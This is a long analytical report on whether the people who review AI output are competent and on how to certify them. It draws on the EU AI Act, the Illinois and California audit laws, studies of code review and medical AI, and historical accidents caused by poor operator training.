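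European standards may settle some of what the Act leaves open. Once the EU publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to that standard meets the requirements the standard covers. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on human oversight in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The public could comment on it until 7 October 2026, so the final version may differ.

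The draft has headings for overload, the review of oversight assignments, training material and testing for automation bias, which are the right subjects for an organisation short of reviewers. However, awareness of automation bias and testing for it together take up less than a page. The only heading on reviewers' competency concerns biometric identification, and no heading mentions examinations, certification, recertification or the number of reviewers. DIN describes the standard as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it will probably influence the manuals providers write more than how deployers staff oversight.

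Standards bodies can write detailed requirements for a job. *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), a 26-page European draft published by the Dutch standards body NEN, sorts what an AI ethicist needs into knowledge, skills and attitudes. A similar document for reviewers would be at least as useful, since there are presumably far more reviewers than AI ethicists.

The Commission must also issue guidelines, and the Omnibus added Article 26 to the subjects they have to cover. Its drafts of May 2026 instead address which systems count as high-risk. Under these drafts, the law firm Arthur Cox explains, a system remains high-risk even if a human is involved in the decision, so a deployer can't avoid the rules by adding a reviewer. Guidelines on the duties themselves were still to come at that point, according to HumanXAI (2026). Spain's AESIA had already published practical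 recommendations on human oversight in December 2025.

### Checklists and tests

Without a detailed standard, an authority has to decide what counts as evidence of competent oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches but, as a position paper, reports no trial of either.

An auditor with a checklist would turn each part of Article 14 into a question. Has the overseer been told about automation bias? Have they had adequate training on the system's limitations? Is there a stop button? This kind of audit is inexpensive, and a small firm can prepare for it. But an organisation can pass every check even if its reviewers never catch an error. Lengthening the list helps only up to a point, because one could keep adding items, from required skills to the maximum length of a reviewing session, with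 no obvious place to stop.

The alternative is an empirical test, in which overseers work with the system for a set period while somebody records whether they detect its faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override it correctly. Such a test could also compare two ways of organising the work. It measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it requires people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues also ask how often to repeat the test, for instance after a software update or a change of personnel. Organisations that lose staff most often would find it hardest to retest after every departure.

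A small test gives only a rough estimate of one person's ability. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the observed rate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 58 to 92 per cent, which covers both a mediocre reviewer and an excellent one. If real errors occur in one case out of 50, a test with the same error rate would need about 1,000 cases to include 20 errors. A higher error rate shortens the test but makes it less realistic, because people watch more carefully when they expect errors.

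For some errors there is also no agreed right answer. Reviewers and auditors can agree that a system misread the date on a diploma, but they may disagree about whether a shortlist is fair, because fairness has several definitions and a system cannot satisfy them all at once.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, with an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear result. That seems reasonable, but neat records can give a clear result and still be misleading, as the Washington metro's files on its train operators were. It would be safer to also test a few organisations at random, including some whose paperwork looks complete.

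### One of two reviewers resigns

Suppose that in 2028 a private employer uses a recruitment system to which the full rules apply. The system rejects 400 applicants a week, and two trained reviewers check 200 rejections each. In a 40-hour week, they have 12 minutes for each rejection. If one reviewer resigns and the other takes over all the work, the time falls to six minutes.

The employer does not have to report the resignation or find a replacement by a set date. The two-person rule does not apply, because the system is not used for biometric identification. If the provider's instructions call for two reviewers, the employer needs two. Otherwise, it may continue with one, provided that person still has the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support arguably includes time to do the work, but the Act sets no minimum, so the employer can claim that six minutes is enough.

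It could also slow down its hiring, have people assess some applications without the system, or train somebody else. It would probably breach Article 26(2) if it assigned an untrained colleague to fill the gap, or ran the system with nobody assigned while the remaining reviewer was ill. But no rule halts the system automatically, as the staffing minimum in effect does for a nuclear reactor. The employer has to suspend use only if it has reason to think that using the system according to its instructions may present a risk.

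The national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act against most deployers, could ask for the instructions, the reviewers' training records, proof that they can overturn a rejection, and the system's logs, and the employer has to cooperate. A public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body, can also obtain documents through this authority if it needs them for its work. IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, has published a consultant's warning that deployers will be judged on whether they can show how they use, monitor and log each system.

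If the logs record decisions, they could help show how thoroughly the reviewers check. Suppose the two reviewers together overturned 24 rejections a week, and the number fell to eight after one resigned, with similar applicants and the same software. This would suggest that the remaining reviewer was checking less thoroughly, although the one who left may just have been more generous. A low number alone would mean little, because a reviewer who agrees with a good system looks the same in the logs as one who agrees with everything.

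The authority would have to check fairly soon, because deployers must keep logs for an appropriate period of at least six months. If a rejected applicant complains after eight months, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the logs. The Act does not expressly require the employer to keep records of reviewers' training.

### Room for variety or for pretence

The Bundesnetzagentur defends flexibility for AI literacy, arguing that no single solution fits every organisation. Much the same applies to oversight. A radiologist who checks AI readings of scans and a clerk who checks loan refusals need different knowledge, and a common examination would either be too general to be useful or test one of them on the other's job. Fixed requirements would also cost a firm with two reviewers proportionately more than a firm with 200. But Langer and colleagues point out that flexibility may deter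 small firms without compliance staff from using AI, because they cannot tell whether they would be within the law.

The main counterargument, from the same paper, is that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. Organisations can always explain afterwards why their approach was the best available. OSE could have satisfied most of a checklist about its station master at Larissa, who had passed his exams and had full authority over the switches. An auditor would have had to ask what "necessary support" meant for a beginner working alone at night, which the Act does not specify.

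The argument for variety is a convincing objection to a common syllabus but a much weaker one to a common procedure. The EU could require every deployer to write down what its reviewers must be able to do, test whether they can do it and keep the results, while leaving the content to each organisation. The FAA does something similar with controllers' training hours, which each facility sets. In some cases, member states can act without waiting for the EU. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act allows them to adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. A country could perhaps use this to limit how many decisions about employees one reviewer may handle in a day.

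## Reviewers of AI output under time and volume pressure

Many people already check AI output at work, although the AI Act's duty to assign competent overseers does not yet apply. They include contractors who rate chatbot answers, programmers who approve AI-written code and doctors who use AI to help with diagnosis. Their preparation ranges from a contractor's induction to a medical degree, but few of them seem to have been tested on whether they can catch an AI system's mistakes.

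### Ten minutes to rate an answer

Google relies on outside firms to supply people who rate answers from its Gemini chatbot and from AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results. The number of raters is not public. The Nation (2025) cites someone who works with raters at GlobalLogic, one of these firms, and who estimates that there are up to 12,000 across seven to ten contractors.

In September 2025 the Guardian published Varsha Bansal's investigation of this work, which Casilli (2025) reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. The article opens with Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas whom a recruiter approached in 2024. Her job description did not mention moderation, but she had to flag violent and sexually explicit material, according to Briefly's summary, *How thousands of overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem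 smart*. Her induction did not warn her about this. She had dozens of tasks a day, with roughly ten minutes for each, and developed anxiety and panic attacks.

Ten minutes is enough to spot an obscene picture, but not to check an answer about drug doses or tax law if the rater knows little about either. GlobalLogic's "super raters", who worked on AI Overviews and Gemini, included writers, teachers and other creative professionals, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. They should be good at judging whether an answer is clear, but people search for almost anything, so raters will often get subjects they don't know well. Chatbots are good at writing answers that sound right, and a rater who has no time to look up a claim can only judge it by how it sounds.

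Ten raters told the Guardian that they had become disillusioned, according to Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*. One complaint was that they worked in silos. Isolation is also bad for training, because newcomers cannot learn from colleagues they never talk to, whereas the station master at Larissa had experienced people to watch.

GlobalLogic may also have been losing the people best able to teach. Outlook Business reports an allegation that after experienced raters asked for better pay and conditions, the company gradually replaced them with cheaper ones. Full-time super raters at first earned $28 to $32 an hour, while later recruits, hired through other contractors, earned $18 to $22. Fortune (2025) covered an earlier labour complaint in which a team leader said GlobalLogic had introduced a policy on "social spaces" after he circulated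 a union survey about pay. If raters are afraid to speak up, managers are less likely to hear that a task is too hard or a time limit too short.

These accounts come largely from workers in dispute with their employer, and GlobalLogic declined to comment to The Nation. But workers at other firms have also complained about speed. In 2023, Appen and Accenture workers who rated Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, described a frantic pace and pay as low as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

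Poor working conditions do not prove that the ratings are wrong. If several people rate the same answer, some of their mistakes will cancel out, but not those that come from shared ignorance of the subject. The companies could show how reliable the ratings are by giving raters answers known to be false and publishing how many they caught, but they do not appear to have done so.

### Twice as many changes for each reviewer

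Programmers who review code are usually better placed than raters, because they do the same kind of work themselves. A developer who wants to change a program opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that a colleague normally checks before it is merged into the main code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this checking at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other things changed over the same period, so the study's main estimate of the effect of AI is smaller, a 1.46-fold increase.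 By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored.

The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review, and the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

The company coped mainly by handing review to software. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers also left written comments on fewer pull requests, down from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share they approved without comment stayed at around half. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of close attention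 to give and to have approved the extra work without it.

A reviewer who leaves no comments may still have read the change carefully. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, the AI-authored ones were no less likely to get a human review. After the doubling target was announced, they also attracted about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them. Reviewers looked less closely at everything because there was so much AI-written code, not because they trusted it more than other code.

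Careful review also remained slow. Before volume rose sharply, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received human comments took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall figures recovered mainly because fewer changes went through this kind of review. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

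### Why a flat revert rate settles little

The company's merge and revert rates stayed roughly flat throughout, but the merge rate is weak evidence that nothing was lost, because the reviewers largely determine it. If they become more lenient, more changes get through.

A revert undoes a change that has already been merged, so it is a better sign that something went wrong. But a revert happens only if somebody notices the fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. A study that counts reverts will miss faults that cause trouble only after it ends, as well as code that works but is hard to maintain.

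The revert rate can also stay the same while the number of faults grows. Suppose a company proposes 1,000 changes a month, of which 50 contain a serious bug. Reviewers catch 30 of these, and the company later reverts half of the other 20, so it reverts about 1 per cent of its changes. With AI, the company then proposes 3,000 changes a month, but the code is cleaner and only 60 contain a serious bug. If the reviewers now catch none of them and the company again reverts half, it still reverts 1 per cent of its changes, but 30 serious bugs remain in the product instead of 10.

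These figures are invented, but something similar may have happened to a lesser degree. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, and their share of all pull requests looked stable only because the total rose faster. Bug fixes rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, although He and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra fixes dealt with new faults or old ones.

The researchers did find some evidence that the AI-written code was not unusually faulty. After merging an AI-authored change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. The developers seem to have been doing more work in general, rather than just fixing more bugs. This test is rough because it does not check whether the bug fix touched the same files as the AI-authored change.

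He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they do not rule out a slower decline. Even if quality did hold, the reason might be the AI reviewers or better AI-written code. To test the human reviewers directly, independent experts could re-examine a random sample of approved changes and count the faults that the first reviewer missed.

### Who may approve a change

He et al. mention no training, test or minimum experience for the company's reviewers. The company uses GitHub, where organisations control approvals through account permissions. A developer may therefore get the right to approve changes along with the rest of their access, and the permission doesn't show why the organisation trusts them.

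Many of the company's extra reviewers were probably new to its code. If total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level and each active developer opened 2.09 times as many, the number of active developers must have grown by about half, much as the number of reviewers did. Some of the additional developers were existing staff, such as managers who returned to programming, but others had presumably just joined. A software company could require a minimum period of experience for reviewers of its most sensitive code, as the FAA does for trainers, but it would then have even fewer people to review that code.

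The study cannot show whether better-prepared reviewers would have coped better, because everyone at the company had the same training and review policy. It cites other research that found the ability to check and debug AI output remains concentrated among experienced developers. This is a reason to ration their time. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes may go through without human review.

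Review is also patchy in public code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of AI agents' pull requests in popular repositories. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, so the share that nobody checked is probably lower. Where there was discussion, AI agents wrote 72 per cent of the comments.

AI developers seem to have much the same problem with their own software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Pull requests with traceable signs of AI authorship were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review than other pull requests. Some of the gap may exist because heavy AI users work on projects where review is lax anyway. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author, so their findings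 may be compatible with this one. Human comments per line of code also fell for every kind of pull request, including those that people apparently wrote themselves.

Reviewers increasingly use AI to review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of the developers it surveyed used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. Between 13 and 23 per cent had AI generate review comments autonomously. Interviews suggested that people turned to these tools because the number of pull requests was growing. Most respondents (89 per cent) checked whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid. A reviewer of AI-written code who does this has two AI outputs to check, the code and the comments on it. If the same model produced both, they may well contain the same misunderstanding.

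### Detection after the AI is switched off

Reviewers who rely on AI may also lose the skill they need to check it, as Bainbridge feared for process operators. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel through a camera. AI can flag possible polyps on the video while the doctor works. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

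In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the system's introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for this fall of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

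Nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, however. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before it, or the time of year may have affected the results. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over a career. The doctors might instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which would be easier to fix. The review's search found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

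A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI and in 27.2 per cent after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 per cent of examinations before using AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent after they stopped. Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and last periods, after adjustment for differences between patients.

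The Norwegian study is better designed because it followed the same doctors through planned periods, but it does not refute the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for finding a polyp, compared with before, has a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean that detection fell from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large a fall as in the Polish study. The doctors also knew they were in a trial, which may have kept them alert, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer examinations in the final period. Routine AI use may therefore weaken unaided detection, but the evidence does not yet establish this.

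It would be hard to measure a change in one doctor's detection rate. If a doctor finds polyps in 30 per cent of examinations, comparing 100 examinations before using AI with 100 after it gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on the difference. One experienced Norwegian doctor's rate fell from 36 to 29 per cent and another's rose from 14 to 28, and either change could be mostly luck. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 examinations in each period to detect a change of five points in a whole group. A hospital that wanted to recertify individuals would do better to test them on recorded examinations with known polyps, including some the AI had missed.

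Hospitals could also adapt Bainbridge's remedy by having doctors occasionally work without AI. In Norway, AI made no significant difference to experienced doctors' detection, so switching it off for them should do patients little harm. Doctors still learning would miss polyps that the AI might have detected, but they need unaided practice to be able to supervise the AI later.

### Twenty hours of training and a wrong diagnosis

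Some doctors follow bad AI advice even after training in how to evaluate it. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants were qualified doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

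Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors were offered its ordinary recommendations, and the other half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in, and gave credit for the reasoning as well as the diagnosis.

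Doctors offered the ordinary advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those offered the flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so if scores on the other three were unaffected, the gap on the cases with errors was about twice as large. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with the ordinary advice and 76.1 per cent with the flawed advice. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the rest may not have seen the errors.

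In the trial, the course did not make doctors immune to flawed AI advice, but it may still have helped. There was no untrained group, and untrained doctors might have done much worse. No group worked without AI either, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. Doctors given flawed advice were compared with doctors given advice that was usually right, which would help those who could not solve a case alone. Some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from trusting bad advice.

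The trial also had far more errors than doctors should meet in practice, which may have made participants more suspicious than usual. On the other hand, real patients can come back with new symptoms, which gives the doctor a second chance.

A certificate of attendance at a course like this is weak evidence that a doctor will catch a wrong answer. The trial comes closer to a useful test, because it recorded how doctors performed when the advice was wrong. A hospital could use a similar exercise to decide who should work with the software unsupervised, and repeat it when the software changes.

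No published study appears to show that certified reviewers of AI output catch more errors than uncertified ones. The research on code review measures workload and comments, the colonoscopy studies measure detection without AI, and everyone in the Pakistani trial had taken the course. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could train and certify a random half of a group of reviewers, give everyone the same cases with known errors a few months later, and compare how many errors each half found. Until then, the case for certifying reviewers rests on analogy with jobs such as air traffic control and on the reasonable assumption that a realistic test is better than none.

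### The auditors that new laws assume

Illinois became the first US state to require independent safety audits of the most advanced AI models when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California and New York already had laws on such models, but Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that neither law requires developers to have their compliance audited.

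The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some developers to hire an auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor must check whether the developer follows the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risk and assess its internal controls. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

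The Act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of such models. This condition applies to the firm, not to the individuals who do the work. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the report must list everyone involved, but the Act does not require any of them to hold a licence, pass an examination or renew a qualification. The reliability of the signature will therefore depend largely on how the firm chooses and prepares its staff.

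Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase has a fairly clear meaning in financial auditing, where accountants have established standards. But as Cooley points out, AI auditors will have to judge whether a model is safe and whether the measures against catastrophic risk work. Two competent auditors might disagree about both, so the audits may not be reliable.

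The Act does more to protect auditors' independence than to establish their competence. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. However, the developer chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the following year, which gives auditors a reason not to be too strict. The rules for individuals are less strict. The report must disclose any conflict of interest on the audit team, but the audit provisions do not require the person who has it to leave the team. That may be a deliberate concession, because many people with the right expertise have presumably worked for the developers.

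Developers may restrict what auditors copy and whether they take notes. Developers have real secrets to protect, but these restrictions make it harder for anyone else to check the auditor's work later. The developer must at least keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

Even an imperfect outside audit can be useful. The blog anintent quotes the policy director of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, complaining that AI companies "grade their own homework". An auditor might learn a good deal by asking a developer how much AI-written code its staff had read and how it had checked that they could find faults in that code.

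In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on outside audits and assessments of AI, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that one of them, AB 1405, concerns the registration of AI auditors and became law on 9 September. The April 2025 version would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and meet certain minimum standards, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

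The 2025 bill defined an AI auditor as a person, partnership or corporation that assesses an AI system on behalf of a third party, according to a California Assembly analysis. This definition doesn't specify what an auditor must know. The bill also covered only audits required by another state law, and California's law on advanced models requires none. A register is still a sensible first step because it lets the state count auditors and remove bad ones from the list, but registration is evidence of competence only if applicants can be rejected.

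Illinois developers have until 2028 to find auditors, and because of the revenue threshold, only a few companies will need one at first. The Act's audit provisions contain no exemption or extra time if there are too few good auditors. A developer facing that deadline and an audit firm that wanted the work would both have a strong incentive to interpret "demonstrated competence" generously.

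## What the cases share and where they differ

There is no direct evidence yet that certificates for AI reviewers work, so anyone who designs one has to learn mainly from older jobs. Of the seven cases below, five ended in a serious accident. In Boston and Washington, inspectors examined control centres that were still running trains.

| Case | Pressure | Weak step | Who signed | Warning beforehand | Link to the outcome, according to investigators |
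|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempi | Loss of most station masters | On-the-job training and final exam | The employer; the regulator approved only the curriculum | Two switch errors in November 2022; a regulator's letter four days before | Inexperience with the panel was a causal factor, the staff shortage an underlying one |
| Boston metro | Vacant posts | Recertification | Nobody checked reliably; later, three senior managers signed each roster | The metro's own records | None assessed (inspection) |
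| Washington metro | Too few controllers | Assessment and sign-off | Supervisors who needed the staff | Federal findings in 2015 | None assessed (audit) |
| USS John S. McCain | Deployment schedule | Trainers' knowledge and sign-off | Qualified sailors, then the captain | More than a third of regional certifications had expired | Insufficient training was part of the probable cause |
| Texas City | Budget cuts | Practice for rare events | Managers, who certified the start-up procedure every year | Audits, a staff survey and the site's own safety plan | Poor training was one of many organisational causes |
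| Three Mile Island | None identified | Examination | A federal regulator | A similar error at another plant in 1977 | Training had neglected serious accidents |
| Uber, Tempe | Wish to run more test cars | Monitoring after sign-off | An Uber mentor | 18 operators caught using phones | Knowledge was not a factor; poor oversight contributed |

The last column is only a rough ranking because investigators use different categories. EODASAAM's *Rail Accident Summary* (2025) separates causal factors from underlying ones, and lists the staff shortage and OSE's management of competence among the underlying factors. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* (2007) attributes the Texas City explosion to failings throughout BP, including the training cuts, but does not specify how much the cuts mattered. BP disputed that budget cuts had harmed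 safety. Its spokesman said the company's own investigation had not named budget decisions as root causes, according to EHS Today's *CSB*.

The McCain and Uber collisions are easier to compare because the NTSB investigated both. It blamed insufficient training only for the McCain collision. That makes the McCain the strongest example of poor qualification leading to an accident, although the main pressure there was the ships' schedule. A shortage of qualified people was the main pressure only at Tempi, Boston and Washington.

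In six of the seven cases, the organisation that decided whether people were ready also needed them at work. The exception is Three Mile Island, where operators passed an outside examination that tested the wrong things. Outside approval can also cover very little. After the Tempi collision, Greece's rail regulator said it had only approved the curriculum OSE proposed, according to ot.gr's *Greek rail watchdog authority finds ‘incomplete, inadequate’ training for newest station masters* (2023).

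A remedy for one weak step may do nothing for another. Boston's signed rosters would not have kept the newly certified station master at Larissa off duty. Outside examiners would have helped in Washington but would not have ensured that anyone watched Uber's videos.

In every case somebody had noticed a problem beforehand, but usually they lacked the power to stop the work. EODASAAM reports that on the night of the Tempi collision, three colleagues more experienced than the station master asked for clarification, pointed out an error or warned of a possible misunderstanding. OSE had no procedure for using such remarks to help a beginner.

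### How a shortage feeds itself

Suppose a control centre has 40 posts and 15 per cent of its staff leave each year. It has to replace six people a year. If 75 per cent of trainees pass, it must take on eight a year. If training lasts nine months, it will have six trainees at any time. The table shows what happens when more people leave.

*Illustration with invented figures: a control centre with 40 posts*

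| Staff leaving each year | Trainees who pass | Length of training | Trainees needed each year | In training at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 75% | 9 months | 8 | 6 |
| 25% | 75% | 9 months | about 13 | 10 |
| 25% | 60% | 12 months | about 17 | about 17 |
| 25% | 100% | 6 months | 10 | 5 |

At 25 per cent, the centre needs trainers for ten people instead of six, and the trainers come from the same staff that is losing people. If the trainers are too busy to teach well, more trainees may fail and the rest may take longer, as in the third row. The centre then needs trainers for about 17 people.

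Whether the centre recovers depends on how many trainees its staff can support. With a 75 per cent pass rate and nine months' training, the number of people who qualify each year equals the number in training at once. A centre that can support one trainee for every five qualified people therefore gains 20 per cent a year before departures. It can fill its vacancies if 15 per cent leave each year, but if 25 per cent leave, it shrinks by about 5 per cent a year and after five years has roughly 31 people in 40 posts. Each departure reduces the number of trainees the centre can take.

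That would be a vacancy rate of 23 per cent. Vacancy rates for some key rail posts in Boston, including control centre dispatchers and supervisors, averaged between 20 and 35 per cent over two years, according to FTA's *Special Directive 22-9* (2022). Vacancies can have other causes, such as low pay or slow hiring, so the match does not prove that Boston was in this loop. But FTA's *Special Directive No. 22-6* (2022) reports that the supervisors who trained dispatchers were also covering dispatchers' shifts, which is the loop's central mechanism. Hiring did not close the gap quickly either. The whole transit authority had 5,781 employees early in the 2023 financial year, up from 5,554 the year before, but its unfilled posts rose from 795 to 898 because it had budgeted for more posts.

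The last row of the table shows why managers are tempted to lower the standard. If everyone passes and the course takes six months, the centre needs trainers for only five people and its roster soon looks full. The standard can fall without anyone openly deciding to certify incompetent staff, for example when a supervisor gives a borderline trainee the benefit of the doubt or a manager drops an exercise that takes too long to arrange.

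Boston also eased the shortage in ways that did not require more training. MBTA's *Corrective Action Plan (CAP) Evaluation Matrix* (2022) describes a plan to recall employees who had recently worked as dispatchers, under a four-month agreement with their union. FTA asked how the authority would extend the agreement, which was a fair question because a new dispatcher might take longer than four months to train. GBH's *MBTA on a hiring blitz to address unsafe staffing levels* (2022) reports that the authority also ran some subway lines at weekend service levels every day that summer. Passengers waited longer, but the centre had less traffic to manage while it recruited.

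### What short tests miss

Shortening a test saves assessors' time at once, but it's easy to overlook that it also makes the test easier for weak reviewers to pass. Suppose a reviewer must catch every seeded error to pass, and all the errors are equally hard to find. The chance of passing is the reviewer's detection rate raised to the power of the number of errors. Someone who catches 70 per cent of errors passes a five-error test with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent.

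*Chance of passing a test that allows no misses*

| Reviewer's true detection rate | 5 errors | 10 errors | 29 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 3% | below 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 5% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 23% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 75% |

The five-error test passes about one weak reviewer in six and fails four in ten of those who catch 90 per cent of errors. If retakes are allowed, a weak reviewer's chance of passing at least once in three attempts rises to 42 per cent. The NRC makes reactor operators wait longer after each failure, which gives them time to learn and discourages repeated guessing. But an employer with a shift to fill has a strong incentive to offer the retake the next morning.

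To show with 95 per cent confidence that a reviewer catches at least 90 per cent of errors, an assessor needs to see them catch 29 errors out of 29. With no misses allowed, 29 is the smallest number of errors for which a reviewer whose true rate was exactly 90 per cent would pass less than 5 per cent of the time. Most reviewers who catch 95 per cent of errors would also fail this test. A test of 46 errors with one miss allowed gives the same confidence and passes slightly more of these good reviewers.

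Both tests take a long time. If one case in ten contains a seeded error and each case takes ten minutes, 29 errors require 290 cases, or about 48 hours of work. An employer could instead seed one error a day into normal work and finish in about six weeks. This takes little of anyone's time, but the reviewer would be handling real cases before the result is known, so somebody else should check those cases until then.

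A test is useful only if weak candidates are more likely to fail it than strong ones. Suppose half the candidates catch 90 per cent of errors and the other half catch 70 per cent. Before any test, a randomly chosen candidate has a 50 per cent chance of being in the better half. That chance rises to 78 per cent for a candidate who passes the five-error test and 93 per cent for one who passes the ten-error test. If everyone passes regardless of ability, it stays at 50 per cent.

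The exams at OSE, which every trainee in the station master's cohort passed comfortably, may have been of this kind. OSE could have checked by giving the same papers to a few people who had not taken the course. If they had passed too, the exams could not have shown whether the training worked.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

After an accident, people tend to judge earlier decisions more harshly because they know how things turned out. Seventeen days after the collision, Greece's rail regulator called the station master's training "incomplete and inadequate" because it could not confirm that trainees had received what the study guide required, according to AMNA's *Training of Larissa station master 'incomplete and inadequate' says rail regulator RAS*. The criticism may well be right, but the course had been just as badly documented in January, when OSE put its graduates to work.

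Warnings written before an accident are better evidence, because the people who wrote them did not know what would happen. Texas City is convincing by that test, because external auditors had raised the problem before the accident and it also appeared in the site's own safety plan. Even these warnings may look more prescient than they were, since a large company produces many warnings and people remember the ones that came true. Nobody has counted how often a similar warning was followed by an uneventful year.

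Accident reports also leave out organisations that trained people badly and had no accident. Four of the five accident inquiries in the first table criticised the training. If 80 per cent of comparable organisations had training that an investigator would criticise, at least four out of five inquiries would criticise it about 74 per cent of the time, even if training had nothing to do with accidents. If only 30 per cent had such training, the figure would be 3 per cent. How strongly the inquiries link weak training to accidents therefore depends on how common weak training is elsewhere, which is unknown.

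The Boston and Washington cases help a little, because the inspectors were not working back from one disaster. They found lapsed certificates, lenient tests and overworked trainers in centres that were running trains every day, which suggests that such weaknesses are fairly common and usually do not lead to a disaster. But FTA inspected Boston's transit authority because of continuing safety problems, and the directive refers to a pattern of incidents, so Boston was not a random choice either.

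Comparing trained and untrained people in the same organisation would be more informative, and OSE had much of the necessary data. Its panel recordings could show how many routes per thousand newly certified and experienced station masters set wrongly on nights with similar traffic. The few known errors do not all point to inexperience. Station masters made two mistakes with remotely operated switches in November 2022, two months before the new recruits were certified, so they must have held older certificates.

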